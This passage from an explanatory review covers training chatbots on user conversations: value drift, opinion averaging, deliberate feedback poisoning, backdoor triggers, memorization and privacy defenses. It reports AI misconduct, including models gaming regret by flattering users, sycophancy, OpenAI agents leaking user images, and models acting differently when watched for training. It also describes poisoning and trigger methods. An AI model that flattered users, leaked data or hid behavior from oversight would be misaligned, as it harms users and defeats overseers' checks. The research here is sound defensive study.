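A more ambitious proposal is to reward models for their effects on users' lives. In *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026), Anderson, Kumar and colleagues argue that providers should offer at least one widely accessible mode trained and tested for long-term well-being. Users would opt in and choose a role for the model: a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. Training would reward outcomes such as less regret and steady progress toward the user's goals. The model would have to explain any pushback, and the user could overrule it.

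Anderson and colleagues acknowledge a credit assignment problem. If a user is happier in her job six months after 40 conversations, it is hard to know which answers helped, or whether any did. Training tends to follow whatever signal is frequent and easy to collect, so a company could set out to reward well-being and end up rewarding sessions that feel productive. Following up on users' lives would also mean collecting more personal information about them.

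A model can also game regret, lowering it by convincing people that they chose well instead of by giving them better advice. Users who had apparently adopted false beliefs still approved of their conversations, and they might also report little regret in a survey. Independent evidence, such as whether someone has paid off a debt, is harder to influence but covers only some of what people care about.

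An opt-in mode also reaches only those who choose it. People who want a chatbot to confirm that their neighbors are spying on them are unlikely to ask for a coach. Those who do opt in may already be more open to criticism, so good results among them wouldn't show that the mode would help everyone.

Another objection is paternalism. Sharma and colleagues warn that an AI that replaces a user's values with its own risks disempowering them, even if the aim is to help them. Letting users overrule the model partly answers this objection, but it also lets them turn off the pushback when they most want the model to agree. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, whose assistant has to override one of her requests to follow the other. She asks it to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, then later tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food.

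They compare eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count, and find serious flaws in all of them. Using only the original preferences can lock people into views they would have outgrown. The most cautious rule allows a policy only if every version of the person, before and after any change, would consider it at least as good as having no AI system. In Bob's case, the only policy it allows is to do nothing.

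A company doesn't need a theory of well-being to judge a response when it can check the outcome. It can count a response that falsely confirms a booking as a failure, even if the user rated it highly. It has no such check when a user asks whether to leave a partner.

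## Whose values a model takes from its users

When no outcome can show which answer is better, as with advice on leaving a partner, the answer depends on the adviser's values. A model trained on conversations takes some of its values from its users, some from the older model that wrote the logged answers, and some from its developer's choices.

### What "values" can mean and how to measure them

A model's values can mean the opinions it states, which aim it prioritizes when two conflict, or how it tends to behave, such as how readily it expresses uncertainty. A company can measure all three before and after training the model on conversation logs.

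Opinions are the easiest values to measure. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) turned 1,498 questions from US opinion polls into a test called OpinionQA. They compared the probability a model gave each answer with how 60 demographic groups had answered, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. OpenAI's davinci, which was not trained on human feedback, scored 0.772 with very conservative Americans and 0.774 with liberals. A related model that was, text-davinci-003, scored 0.661 and 0.721, so it matched both groups less well, especially very conservative Americans. It also gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99 percent.

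OpenAI trained models of this kind largely on contractors' judgments, so the result shows that feedback can change a model's opinions, but it doesn't show what effect users' feedback would have. Santurkar and colleagues call their test a probe and warn developers against simply maximizing the score, because a perfect match with the US public may not be desirable.

Multiple-choice tests can also mislead. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* that three pretrained models picked the first option on about 95 to 100 percent of such questions. A company that used these answers as a baseline would mistake the models' habit of picking the first option for opinions.

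Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, avoided this by having models write free-form answers. They asked 550 questions on 11 topics at intervals during training and used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supportive, opposed or neutral. When they fine-tuned a small Llama model on WildChat, the probability of a neutral answer about immigration rose by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. This is probably because GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides, had written many of the answers in WildChat. A company that trains a model to imitate logged answers may therefore pass on the old model's opinions instead of its users'.

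Further training on UltraFeedback, a standard set of preference pairs, usually changed the models' positions less, because the preferred and rejected answers mostly expressed the same values. But with one training method, support for action on climate change rose by 27 points.

A company can measure a model's priorities by writing cases in which the model has to give up one value for another. For example, a user might ask for an honest opinion of a wedding speech an hour before delivering it. A model may praise a bad speech even if its stated values include honesty, so the company should tally its responses across many such cases.

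Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, define a model's values as traits visible in its text, and had a language model list the traits in answers to 6,360 ordinary writing requests. Such labels need checking, since human annotators found empathy in only 38 percent of the examples that the software had selected for it. This may be because people take empathy for granted in a chatbot.

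The company could test whether users' reactions caused a change by comparing the model with a copy trained on shuffled reactions, as in the eBay study.

### Averaging over users who disagree

Suppose users ask whether to give up a job abroad to care for a parent. Sixty percent prefer answers that put family first, and 40 percent prefer answers that put the career first. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove that ideal training with RLHF or DPO leads to

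π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · p^(1/β),

where p is the share of users who prefer answer y, π₀ is the starting policy and β is the weight of the KL penalty. They put the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1. If β is 0.1 and the starting model gives both answers equally often, the ratio between them becomes (0.6/0.4)¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. The trained model puts family first 98.3 percent of the time. Even a 52 to 48 split becomes 69 to 31.

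The same calculation turned a mild preference for agreement into near-universal sycophancy. The reward model cannot distinguish a population split between two firm, opposite views from one in which everyone leans slightly one way.

The starting model's bias can also outweigh users' preferences. If the starting model puts family first only 1 percent of the time, the trained model does so 37 percent of the time, even though most users prefer that choice. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the extreme case "preference collapse", in which a one-sided starting model causes training to discard an opinion almost entirely.

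Slocum and colleagues propose splitting the KL penalty into two parts, one that keeps the model's answers varied and one that keeps the model near its starting point. With the right setting, a 60/40 split among users produces a 60/40 split in answers. But fewer users then get the answer they prefer. If the model picks at random in those proportions, 52 percent do (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), compared with almost 60 percent when it nearly always gives the majority's answer. Proportional answers let some users see the minority view, but an answer that sets out both considerations, or a question about what matters most to them, would serve a user with a sick parent better.

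Favoring the majority is also useful when disagreement is mostly error. Annotators disagreed on 37 percent of comparisons in HH-RLHF, and Slocum and colleagues note that much of this may be noise. If 60 percent of users say a piece of code works and 40 percent say it doesn't, a model shouldn't write broken code 40 percent of the time to match that split.

To test the effect of opinion splits, Liu and colleagues trained three models with 7 to 8 billion weights on survey questions. They varied the share of examples with one group's majority answer from 0 to 100 percent. The groups were Democrats and Republicans, people with more and less education, and evangelical Protestants and everyone else. On reworded versions of the training questions, the models leaned toward the more common side by about 12 percentage points more than their data did. On new questions they leaned the same way, but usually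 less than the data did.

When the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, their answers stayed close to the proportions in the data. Many current models reason this way, so the formula may overstate the problem for them. The training examples were survey answers, which state opinions much more clearly than most chatbot conversations do.

Further supervised fine-tuning on balanced data removed political leanings, but a strongly one-sided model trained with DPO needed a clear majority of examples from the other side. When Liu and colleagues trained small models on a one-sided model's answers to mathematics problems, the small models' opinions also shifted toward that model's side. A company that trains a new model on its logs could therefore pass on the old model's politics even after removing every political conversation.

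### Narrow training that spreads

Feedback on one subject can affect a model's answers on others. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of identical models on simulated ratings, with 90 percent Democratic raters for one copy and 90 percent Republican raters for the other. On 160 new questions that divide the parties, the two copies gave different answers 41 percent of the time for a small Qwen model, 21 percent for GPT-OSS-20B and 12 percent for Mistral-7B. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because the researchers didn't compare copies trained on the same mix of raters. But in all 15 runs, the average difference matched the raters' politics.

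They then left whole subjects, such as foreign policy, out of training and tested the models on those. Qwen kept at least about two-thirds of its political gap. The effect of feedback on Mistral carried over reliably only to economic policy and welfare, and GPT-OSS's results varied with the subject and the wording of the prompt. Feedback on some subjects can therefore change a model's answers on others, but it is hard to predict when it will.

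Arora and colleagues found similar side effects when they trained eight models to favor one of 15 behavioral traits at a time, such as curiosity, privacy or humor. Training for one trait also changed how often others appeared, and in every case it made the models sound more human, validating and sycophantic. Users who reward a chatbot for being funny may therefore also make it less likely to challenge them.

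A model's training can affect which users persuade it. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) adapted the same model to political articles from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia. After training on Wikipedia, the model adopted left-wing users' views 13.1 percentage points more often than right-wing users' views. After training on Grokipedia, it adopted left-wing users' views 1.2 points less often. If a company trains on conversations in which the model adopted users' views, some users' opinions will have an advantage unrelated to their arguments.

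These effects could make competing products more different. Törnberg and colleagues cite an experiment with 1,884 Americans in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. If each company trains on its own users' feedback, the models may diverge, which could divide users further. In a small test, the two copies disagreed on 31.9 percent of questions when they learned from separate audiences and 3.8 percent when they learned from the general population. The 90/10 split was a deliberate stress test, and nobody has shown that users respond to the differences such training creates.

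### The lock-in hypothesis

Users can also take on a model's views, and later models can learn those views from the users. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this cycle could entrench false beliefs in a whole population. Similarly, a person might tell a friend a rumor, later hear the friend repeat it, and take that as confirmation.

In their mathematical model, n users estimate an unknown quantity from their own observations and report their beliefs to an AI. The AI combines the reports and sends the result back, and each user treats it as independent evidence although it contains their own opinion. If the AI gives each user's belief a weight λ₁ and users give the AI's belief a weight λ₂, the group is certain to settle on a false answer when

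n · λ₁ · λ₂ > 1.

With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough. But the result depends on λ₁ staying the same as the group grows. If the AI divides its trust equally, so that λ₁ = 1/n, the condition becomes λ₂ > 1, so users would have to trust the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each opinion less weight in a larger group.

The researchers also ran simulations in which a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. Another copy of the model played an authority that summarized everyone's opinions for the group, and the simulated people then revised their views. On all four topics, the group ended up close to one extreme. The simulations show how lock-in could happen, but they are weak evidence that real people would behave this way, because the researchers told the simulated people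 how much to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence.

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence about real users in WildChat. They extracted about 5.4 million concepts from its conversations and selected the 2.5 percent most closely related to morality, politics or religion. They measured how the variety of these concepts in users' messages changed over time. It fell for users of GPT-4 but rose for users of GPT-3.5.

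They next looked for sudden changes in the trend when WildChat switched to a new version of a model, since most other influences change gradually. On their main measure, the trend turned downward at all three switches they could study. They then analyzed the most active 1 percent of users, accounting for differences between individuals. The results were in the same direction on all six measures, but only two were statistically significant.

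Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. A new version may attract different users or be better at particular tasks, and either could narrow the range of subjects people discuss. The analysis doesn't establish that the new versions had learned from users' earlier conversations, which the hypothesis requires. People can also talk about fewer subjects without agreeing more about any of them. Companies could get better evidence by giving randomly chosen users a model trained without recent conversations and comparing how their views and other users' views change.

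*Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) suggests that models can influence people's values without making those values more alike. In its experiment, conversations with three commercial models temporarily moved participants' priorities toward personal concerns, but the researchers detected no convergence in participants' values or in the advice they gave. Training on these people's later messages could still pass the shift on to the next model, and a test that measured only diversity would not detect it.

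### Who should decide

The democratic case for learning from users is that the alternative gives more power to very few people. About 40 contractors judged the answers that trained InstructGPT, whereas ChatGPT has more than a billion users. If a developer makes a model preachy or politically one-sided, users can push back by complaining, and they may raise problems that no committee would have thought of.

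A thumbs up shows that a user liked an answer, but that user may not want the model to treat everyone the same way. A woman may enjoy hearing that she was right in a quarrel with her sister, yet want the chatbot to be fair when her sister asks about the same quarrel. Heavy users also have far more influence than light ones, and people who don't use the product have none, even if its answers affect them.

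Törnberg and colleagues oppose leaving these decisions to market share or to whoever gives the most feedback. Pooling feedback from different groups would keep models from diverging, but someone still has to decide "whose preferences define the shared target". They call for transparent procedures, independent oversight and public participation, and suggest that companies may need shared standards. A deliberative panel, in which members of the public hear evidence and discuss it before deciding, would fit this proposal and capture more considered views than clicks do. But someone has to choose its members, and it can't rule on every kind of conversation. Törnberg and colleagues also acknowledge that companies have a commercial reason to please their existing users.

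Liu and colleagues think a model should ideally have no systematic preference between two groups. Whether this is neutral depends on how one draws the groups. In their comparison of evangelical Protestants with everyone else, a model that agreed equally with both groups would give a minority of Americans as much weight as all the others combined.

Developers also use written principles, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec. The public can read and criticize these, unlike a reward model's weights, but the developer writes them and decides what they mean in practice. The side effects that Arora and colleagues found are also a concern here, because training a model to follow one principle can change behavior that the document doesn't cover. Written principles therefore need the same before-and-after tests as user feedback.

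Personalization gives each user a model that reflects their own values, which seems to avoid the dispute except when a request affects other people. The 40 percent in the earlier example would no longer get advice based on the majority's values, but personalization can also make a model more sycophantic. When Törnberg and colleagues trained models on feedback labeled with the user's party, Mistral learned to give Democrats and Republicans different answers to about a fifth of new questions, while Qwen did so for only 3 to 4 percent.

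A personal model can also slow changes in its user's values. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) simulates assistants that each keep a running average of their user's past values and pull the user toward it. If an assistant closes a tenth of the gap between this average and the user's current values each week, almost half the gap remains seven weeks after the user changes their mind. Faster updating would reduce this lag but make the assistant react more to passing moods.

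The evidence from real users covers only short periods. In Google DeepMind's *Tailored to you* (2026), 992 people asked a model for advice daily for five days. Several changes in how the participants interacted with the model came mainly from repeated use rather than personalization, but those with personalized models differed in how they sought advice and shared information. Five days is too short to show whether personalization makes people's values harder to change.

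### Users who steer training on purpose

Some users try to change a model for everyone. The best-known example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 and took offline within 16 hours because it was posting racist and sexist messages. Some of what happened required no learning, although people often describe Tay as a model that users taught to be racist. According to Ethics Unwrapped's *IA y confianza* (2025), Tay had a "repeat after me" function that made it easy for users to get it to post offensive messages. In another case, a user suggested a conspiracy theory about the September 11 attacks, and Tay then stated it as fact. A chatbot can do this using the message it has just received, without any change to its weights.

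Microsoft described Tay as a learning system in its first statement, quoted by Ingram (2016): "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate." In a later apology, which appears in MSPoweruser's *Here's how Tay went wrong, and what Microsoft is doing about it*, the company promised to limit "technical exploits" but said it could not predict every misuse. Neither statement shows how much users changed Tay's lasting behavior, so the case is better evidence that hostile users will attack a public chatbot than that they can retrain one.

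Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) give more direct evidence in *LLM Hypnosis*. They simulated a user who could only write prompts and rate the answers, and mixed this user's feedback with ordinary feedback. After training with KTO, a small open model chose a false statement about an invented animal in 65 percent of multiple-choice tests, up from 5 percent. Its scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a company that checked only those scores would not have noticed the effect.

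The attack was much weaker when the model answered in its own words. The model usually went back to what it had known before, and even when half of 10,000 training examples came from the attacker, it gave the false claims in only 16 percent of answers. Insecure code was easier to plant and appeared in 60 percent of open-ended coding answers. With DPO, the model chose the false statement in about 11 percent of multiple-choice tests. In the standard setup, a tenth of the training data came from the attacker, far more than one person could supply to a large product. But the number of malicious ratings mattered more than their share, so a company can't rely on millions of honest users to offset them.

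Adding ordinary data can even strengthen an attack. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) studied backdoors, behaviors that appear only when a prompt contains a particular feature, the trigger. In a harmless example, they trained a model on number lists from another copy of it that they had told to answer in German. The lists contained no German, and every request for them included the name Michael. A model trained only on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added many ordinary lists from requests without the name, the model answered in German to 72 percent of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

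Clarke and colleagues suggest that the ordinary examples provide a contrast. If every example contains the name, the model has no reason to connect the name with the hidden behavior. If it also sees the same task without the name, the name becomes the best explanation for the difference. The effect also occurred with harmful behavior. A model trained on a mixture of ordinary answers and examples of cheating on tasks gave misaligned answers 15.7 percent of the time under the instructions that had accompanied the cheating, compared with 6.7 percent when the training left out the ordinary answers. Adding the ordinary answers didn't raise the rate under normal instructions.

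These experiments used small models and example answers instead of users' ratings, so they don't show that someone could do this through a chatbot's feedback buttons. However, they reveal a weakness in checking suspicious conversations separately, because a batch with no effect on its own may have one after the company mixes it with the rest of its logs.

A company can limit how much any one person contributes, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. It can also judge each rating against the user's whole record, which reduced the damage from trolls in Meta's tests. Neither measure is enough against someone with many accounts, so the company should also test the model after training on the full mixture, using open-ended questions and prompts that resemble the training data, and keep the previous version in case it has to undo the update. Tests and logs can still be misleading if the model behaves differently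 when its context indicates that a conversation will be used for training.

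## Memorization of confidential inputs

Users can also change a model without meaning to. A lawyer might paste a draft contract into a chatbot just to get a summary, but if the company trains on that conversation, a later model may be able to write out parts of the contract for a stranger.

A language model has memorized a training example when its weights store that specific example and the model can reproduce it. Extraction means getting the model to output the example. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) describes the usual test. Researchers split a training text into a beginning and a continuation, give the model the beginning, and count the text as extracted if the model writes the continuation word for word. A common threshold is 50 tokens in a row.

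A match between a model's output and a training example doesn't alone prove memorization, because some continuations are easy to guess. Any decent coding model will close the bracket after "range(10", as Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024) point out in *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*. They therefore compare the model with a control model that wasn't trained on the example. They count an example as memorized only if the trained model's output is within about one edit per ten characters of the original and the control model's output isn't. Strictly, each example needs its own control model, but training that many would take far too much compute, so they use one control for all of them.

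### Canaries and exposure

A model can store a secret without ever writing it in a test. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *The Secret Sharer*, developed a more sensitive measure. Testers add an invented secret, called a canary, to the training data, such as "Maya's door code is 4731", with the digits chosen at random. After training, they work out how probable the model finds each of the 10,000 possible codes and rank them from most to least likely. Then

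exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the true secret).

If the true code ranks 5,000th, its exposure is 1, which is typical of a model that never saw it. If it ranks 100th, its exposure is 6.6, and if it ranks first, 13.3, the maximum. A model that has learned nothing about the code will rank it 100th or better only 1 percent of the time, so an exposure of 6.6 is good evidence of memorization. At that exposure, an attacker might still need a hundred guesses to find the code.

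Carlini and colleagues also trained a small model on emails from the energy company Enron and recovered three real credit card or social security numbers from it in under an hour.

A company can cheaply run canary tests on its own logs before each release, but a canary only measures the risk of memorization for text like itself. If the canary is a random number that appears once, the test gives little information about the risk for a contract that appears 300 times.

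### Four kinds of leak

People use the word "leak" for events with different causes:

| What happens | Example | Possible if the company never trains on the chat? |
|---|---|---|
| A model reproduces text from its weights | A stranger's prompt brings up a customer's phone number | No |
| Someone infers that a record was in the training data | An insurer learns that a clinic trained its model on a man's file | No |
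| Someone steals or misuses stored logs | A hacker copies a database of chats | Yes |
| A person reviews the chat | A contractor recognizes a neighbor | Yes |

Membership inference is the attempt to determine whether a record was in a model's training data. The attacker already has the text and checks whether the model assigns it a higher probability than similar texts. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) found that such attacks on pretraining data barely beat guessing in most settings. Models usually see most of that data only once or a few times. Conversation logs used for fine-tuning may be easier to detect, because developers often train on a small fine-tuning set many times.

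Leaks from a model's memorized training data are easy to confuse with leaks from stored conversations. In March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other people's conversations because of a bug in the software that fetched stored data. The model's weights were not involved.

### Why conversation logs are riskier than web pages

A chat may contain the only copy of a password, a diagnosis or an unfiled patent, whereas most web text was already public before a model was trained on it. Some of these secrets are short, so a model only has to memorize a few tokens to be able to reveal them.

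Training only on the model's answers doesn't prevent memorization of confidential inputs, because answers can repeat them. If a user asks a chatbot to correct the spelling in a contract, the answer is the corrected contract, and a model that learns to imitate that answer learns to write the contract.

Logs also repeat text. If a company turns a ten-turn conversation into ten training examples, each including the conversation up to that point, the user's first message appears in all ten. If 300 employees paste the same merger memo to ask different questions about it, the memo appears in 300 conversations that otherwise look unrelated. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) found that models generated a sequence that occurred ten times in their training data about 1,000 times as often as one that occurred once. A model may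 therefore be much more likely to reproduce a confidential document that many colleagues use than one person's secret.

### How the risk depends on the use

The risk also depends on which of the uses described at the start the company chooses for the log. Pappu and colleagues, at Google, measured this for a code completion model with 1.8 billion weights. They had a larger model write 6,554 Python examples, many of them about encryption. Into about 1,500 of these they inserted one of 100 invented file paths that looked personal, such as a folder under the name Megan Collins, so each path appeared about 15 times. The table shows how much the final models reproduced.

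| How the examples entered training | Whole examples memorized | Personal file paths reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation (direct fine-tuning) | 17.6% | 50% |
| Training a reward model, followed by reinforcement learning | 0.9% | 0% |
| Direct preference learning, 2 billion weights | 18.2% | 0.6% |
| Direct preference learning, 7 billion weights | 19.5% | 0.6% |

Imitation trains the model to predict the text itself, token by token. A reward model gives only a score for each answer, and one number contains very little information about a file path. The KL penalty might also have explained the difference, so Pappu and colleagues weakened it. The model then answered everything with "#", which starts a comment in Python, apparently because many of the rewarded lines were comments. When the researchers removed the comments from the reward model's training data, the model still didn't produce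 the file paths.

During reinforcement learning, the company uses only the prompts from the log. Pappu and colleagues split such prompts into two 50-token halves and found that the model could complete fewer than 0.5 percent of them from the first half, even after 70 passes over the data.

Later training doesn't reliably remove what a model memorized earlier. Of 319 examples that a model had memorized during fine-tuning, between 43 and 47 percent remained memorized after reinforcement learning. Retention of file paths depended more on the KL penalty, which keeps a model close to its starting point and so also preserves what it had memorized. The model reproduced the paths 54.8 percent of the time before reinforcement learning, and just as often afterwards under the strongest penalty, but only 12.6 percent of the time under the weakest.

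Pappu and colleagues conclude that RLHF is safer for sensitive data than direct preference learning, the family of methods that includes DPO, but the evidence is weaker than it appears from the table. They tested direct preference learning on different models, from the Gemma family, and its rate for personal file paths was only 0.6 percent, compared with zero for RLHF. They also didn't test reproduction in the reward model, which gave clearly higher scores to the rewarded examples it had trained on. Someone with access to those scores might be able to use them to infer whether an example was in the training data (membership inference).

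Their results also predate some current methods. In hindsight self-distillation, the user's next message changes the probability of every token, which gives the model far more information than a score would. A model that can learn to guess "order_date" from a complaint could in principle learn a password the same way.

### Extraction results from 2025 and 2026

Newer work is less reassuring about post-training data. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) studied OLMo 2, an open model whose developers published all its training data, including 939,000 fine-tuning examples. The researchers gave the model only the markers that open a user's turn and had it generate both a question and an answer. They then looked for training examples with nearly the same meaning. They found that models readily reproduce examples from fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and that tests for matching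 wording would have missed at least nine-tenths of them.

Whether a paraphrase counts as a leak depends on the secret. A paraphrase of a merger plan reveals as much as the original, whereas a password is useful only when exact. Pappu and colleagues looked only for close copies, so their low figures don't rule out leaks through paraphrase. However, OLMo 2's fine-tuning data consist largely of similar exercises, so a model can produce something close to a typical mathematics problem without having memorized any particular one.

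Commercial models can also reproduce long texts. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) tested four of them on well-known books. Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced about 77 percent of the first Harry Potter novel without any bypassing of its safeguards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced about 96 percent of a book after the researchers bypassed its safeguards, while GPT-4.1 stopped at about 4 percent. Safety training can therefore leave memorized text in the weights. But popular novels are copied and quoted all over the internet, so the experiment is weak evidence about a text that one user pasted once.

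It also shows how hard it is for an outsider to prove a leak. Because the researchers didn't know what the companies had trained on, they counted only passages so long and so close to the original that memorization was by far the best explanation. A four-digit code can't meet that standard, because a model could produce it by chance. To prove that a short secret leaked, outsiders need canaries or the company's cooperation.

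Even researchers who know what a model was trained on need a control set of text it has not seen. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) tests open models on 10,000 Enron emails from their training data and 2,000 other emails that supposedly were not in it. The researchers first had to remove emails that contained news articles, because the models could have learned those articles from the web.

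Tests that take only the model's most likely answer can also understate the risk. If a model writes a secret once in every 1,000 random attempts on average, a single test will almost certainly miss it, but someone who tries 1,000 times has a 63 percent chance of seeing it. None of these experiments extracted a private conversation from a commercial chatbot.

### Lee Luda and Samsung

Lee Luda is the best-known case of a chatbot repeating private messages. The South Korean company Scatter Lab released the chatbot in December 2020 and withdrew it within weeks, after it made hateful remarks and gave users what looked like real people's names, addresses and bank details. Scatter Lab had developed it with about 9.4 billion messages that some 600,000 people had uploaded to its relationship advice apps. The company had not removed their names or phone numbers. In April 2021 South Korea's data protection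 authority fined Scatter Lab 103.3 million won, about $93,000.

The authority also found that Luda replied by choosing from a database of about 100 million sentences written by women in their twenties. When it repeated someone's address, it was probably copying a stored sentence instead of generating one from its weights. The case therefore shows the harm of reusing private messages without consent, but it is poor evidence of memorization. Deleting a sentence from the database would have stopped Luda from choosing it, whereas a model that has memorized a sentence can still produce it after the sentence is deleted from the training data.

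Korean media reported that in March 2023, within about three weeks of Samsung's chip division allowing ChatGPT, employees pasted source code into it twice and a meeting transcript once. There is no sign that ChatGPT later reproduced any of this material. Samsung limited the length of prompts and in May banned ChatGPT and similar tools on its devices.

At the time, OpenAI trained on consumer chats by default, so it could have used Samsung's code. No public report shows that another user received any of it. A model may still have memorized the code, since few people outside Samsung would have recognized it in a response. Either way, Samsung lost control of the code once it was on OpenAI's servers.

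### Images that OpenAI's agents posted

In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users on image-hosting sites. Mills (2026) reports in *OpenAI models posted user images online in latest security episode* that the users had not opted out of training and that the agents posted the images as unlisted links. According to *OpenAI rogue agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users* (Oreskovic, 2026), OpenAI had stored the images to train its models, and the agents apparently took them from that training data.

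This was a leak of stored files and did not require a model to memorize anything. Opting out early enough would have protected these users by keeping their images out of the training data. Preventing memorization would not have helped, because a company has to hold the original images to train on them.

*OpenAI's rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI removes account details before training and uses software to strip out names, contact details and account numbers. OpenAI therefore can't link the 53 leaked images to accounts, which protects users but presumably also prevents it from warning the people affected. People familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that its anonymized data may still contain personal details. OpenAI has had most of the images removed but has not revealed whether they show real people.

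### The dispute over Anthropic's enzyme discovery

A user's confidential ideas could also help a model without reappearing word for word. On September 23, 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* that Claude had found the enzyme system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". About 950 agents searched DNA databases for 21 hours and picked out an enzyme in viruses that infect bacteria because it lay next to a long series of repeated DNA sequences, a layout that resembles the gene-editing system CRISPR.

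Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, objected that his team had studied the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year. The team hadn't published this, but it had used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) reports that he worried Anthropic had trained later models on that information. Anthropic replied that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts", that its molecular biology team has no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) reports that Mestre is giving up Claude anyway.

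Mestre later made a more limited claim. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that he doesn't accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work and accepts that he can't show it did. He thinks it's more likely that existing knowledge and human guidance played a larger part than Anthropic's account suggests.

The match between the two findings is weak evidence that Claude learned from Mestre's chats. The repeats are visible in DNA databases, so a capable model could find them without his drafts. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, said that many researchers knew about such systems. Anthropic's terms have allowed it to train on some consumer chats since 2025, but that permission isn't evidence that it trained on Mestre's.

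Anthropic's evidence for an independent discovery comes from its technical report, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and four colleagues, all of whom work for Anthropic. They write that the agents' transcripts show Claude noticing the repeats while looking directly at the DNA, and they link this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This is good evidence about how Claude recognized the pattern, but it doesn't rule out that earlier training made this enzyme seem more worth examining than thousands of others.

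An independent auditor could make more progress by searching the training data for distinctive passages from Mestre's drafts. If a search of all the data found nothing, it would be very unlikely that the model was trained directly on the chats. If it found the drafts, the auditor would still have to show that they influenced the model's output. The cleanest test would be to train the same model without the drafts and repeat the enzyme search, but that would cost far too much for a frontier model.

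An easier test would use exposure. The auditor would take arbitrary details from the drafts that Mestre has never made public and that nobody could derive from DNA, such as internal sample names, and check whether the model ranks them above invented alternatives. The auditor could also run the search with a model whose training ended before Mestre shared his work. If that model found the repeats, the drafts weren't necessary, but if it didn't, it might just be less capable.

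### Defenses and their costs

Software can remove names, phone numbers and passwords before training, but even a filter that catches 99 percent of 10 million phone numbers leaves 100,000 in the data. Filters also can't recognize every secret by its form. "We're closing the Leeds plant in May" contains no personal identifier, and a few facts about an illness and a workplace can identify someone even after their name is removed. A stricter filter removes more secrets but also damages useful data, such as the names in a short story or the strings in a program.

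**Deduplication** removes repeated text and works best on text that many people pasted, such as a memo shared by 300 colleagues. It has to detect near-copies, since each person may have pasted a different part. It doesn't protect a secret that occurs only once in the data, and the model will still see that secret 16 times if the developer trains for 16 epochs, as Ouyang and colleagues did when fine-tuning InstructGPT. Removing duplicates also discards information about which requests are common.

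**Differential privacy** puts a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the trained model. Training is random, so the limit applies to probabilities. Take any two datasets that differ only in one user's data, and any set S of possible trained models. User-level differential privacy requires that

P(model is in S, with the user) ≤ e^ε · P(model is in S, without the user) + δ,

and the same with the two datasets swapped. Here δ is a tiny allowance for failure, and a smaller ε means stronger protection. If δ is negligible, e^ε is the largest likelihood ratio that an attacker can get from the model. With ε = 1, an attacker who thought there was a 50 percent chance that someone's chats were in the data can become at most 73 percent sure.

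User-level differential privacy limits each user's effect on a model update and adds enough random noise to hide it. Protecting whole users matters because one person may mention the same illness in 50 chats. But the guarantee weakens when several people share a secret. If 300 employees paste the same memo, a privacy limit of ε per user becomes 300ε for the memo, which is useless in practice, so a company still needs to deduplicate its training data.

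Google uses differential privacy to train the models that predict the next word in Gboard, its phone keyboard. *Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees* (McMahan and Thakurta, 2022) describes a Spanish-language model with ε = 8.9, trained over 2,000 rounds with about 6,500 phones in each. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that by 2023 Google had deployed more than 20 models with differential privacy guarantees and required such guarantees for every new Gboard model of this kind.

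In the worst case, ε = 8.9 gives little protection, because it would allow an attacker to go from 50 percent to 99.99 percent certainty. Real attackers usually learn much less. Carlini and colleagues found that differentially private training stopped them from extracting canaries even when ε was too large to give a meaningful guarantee.

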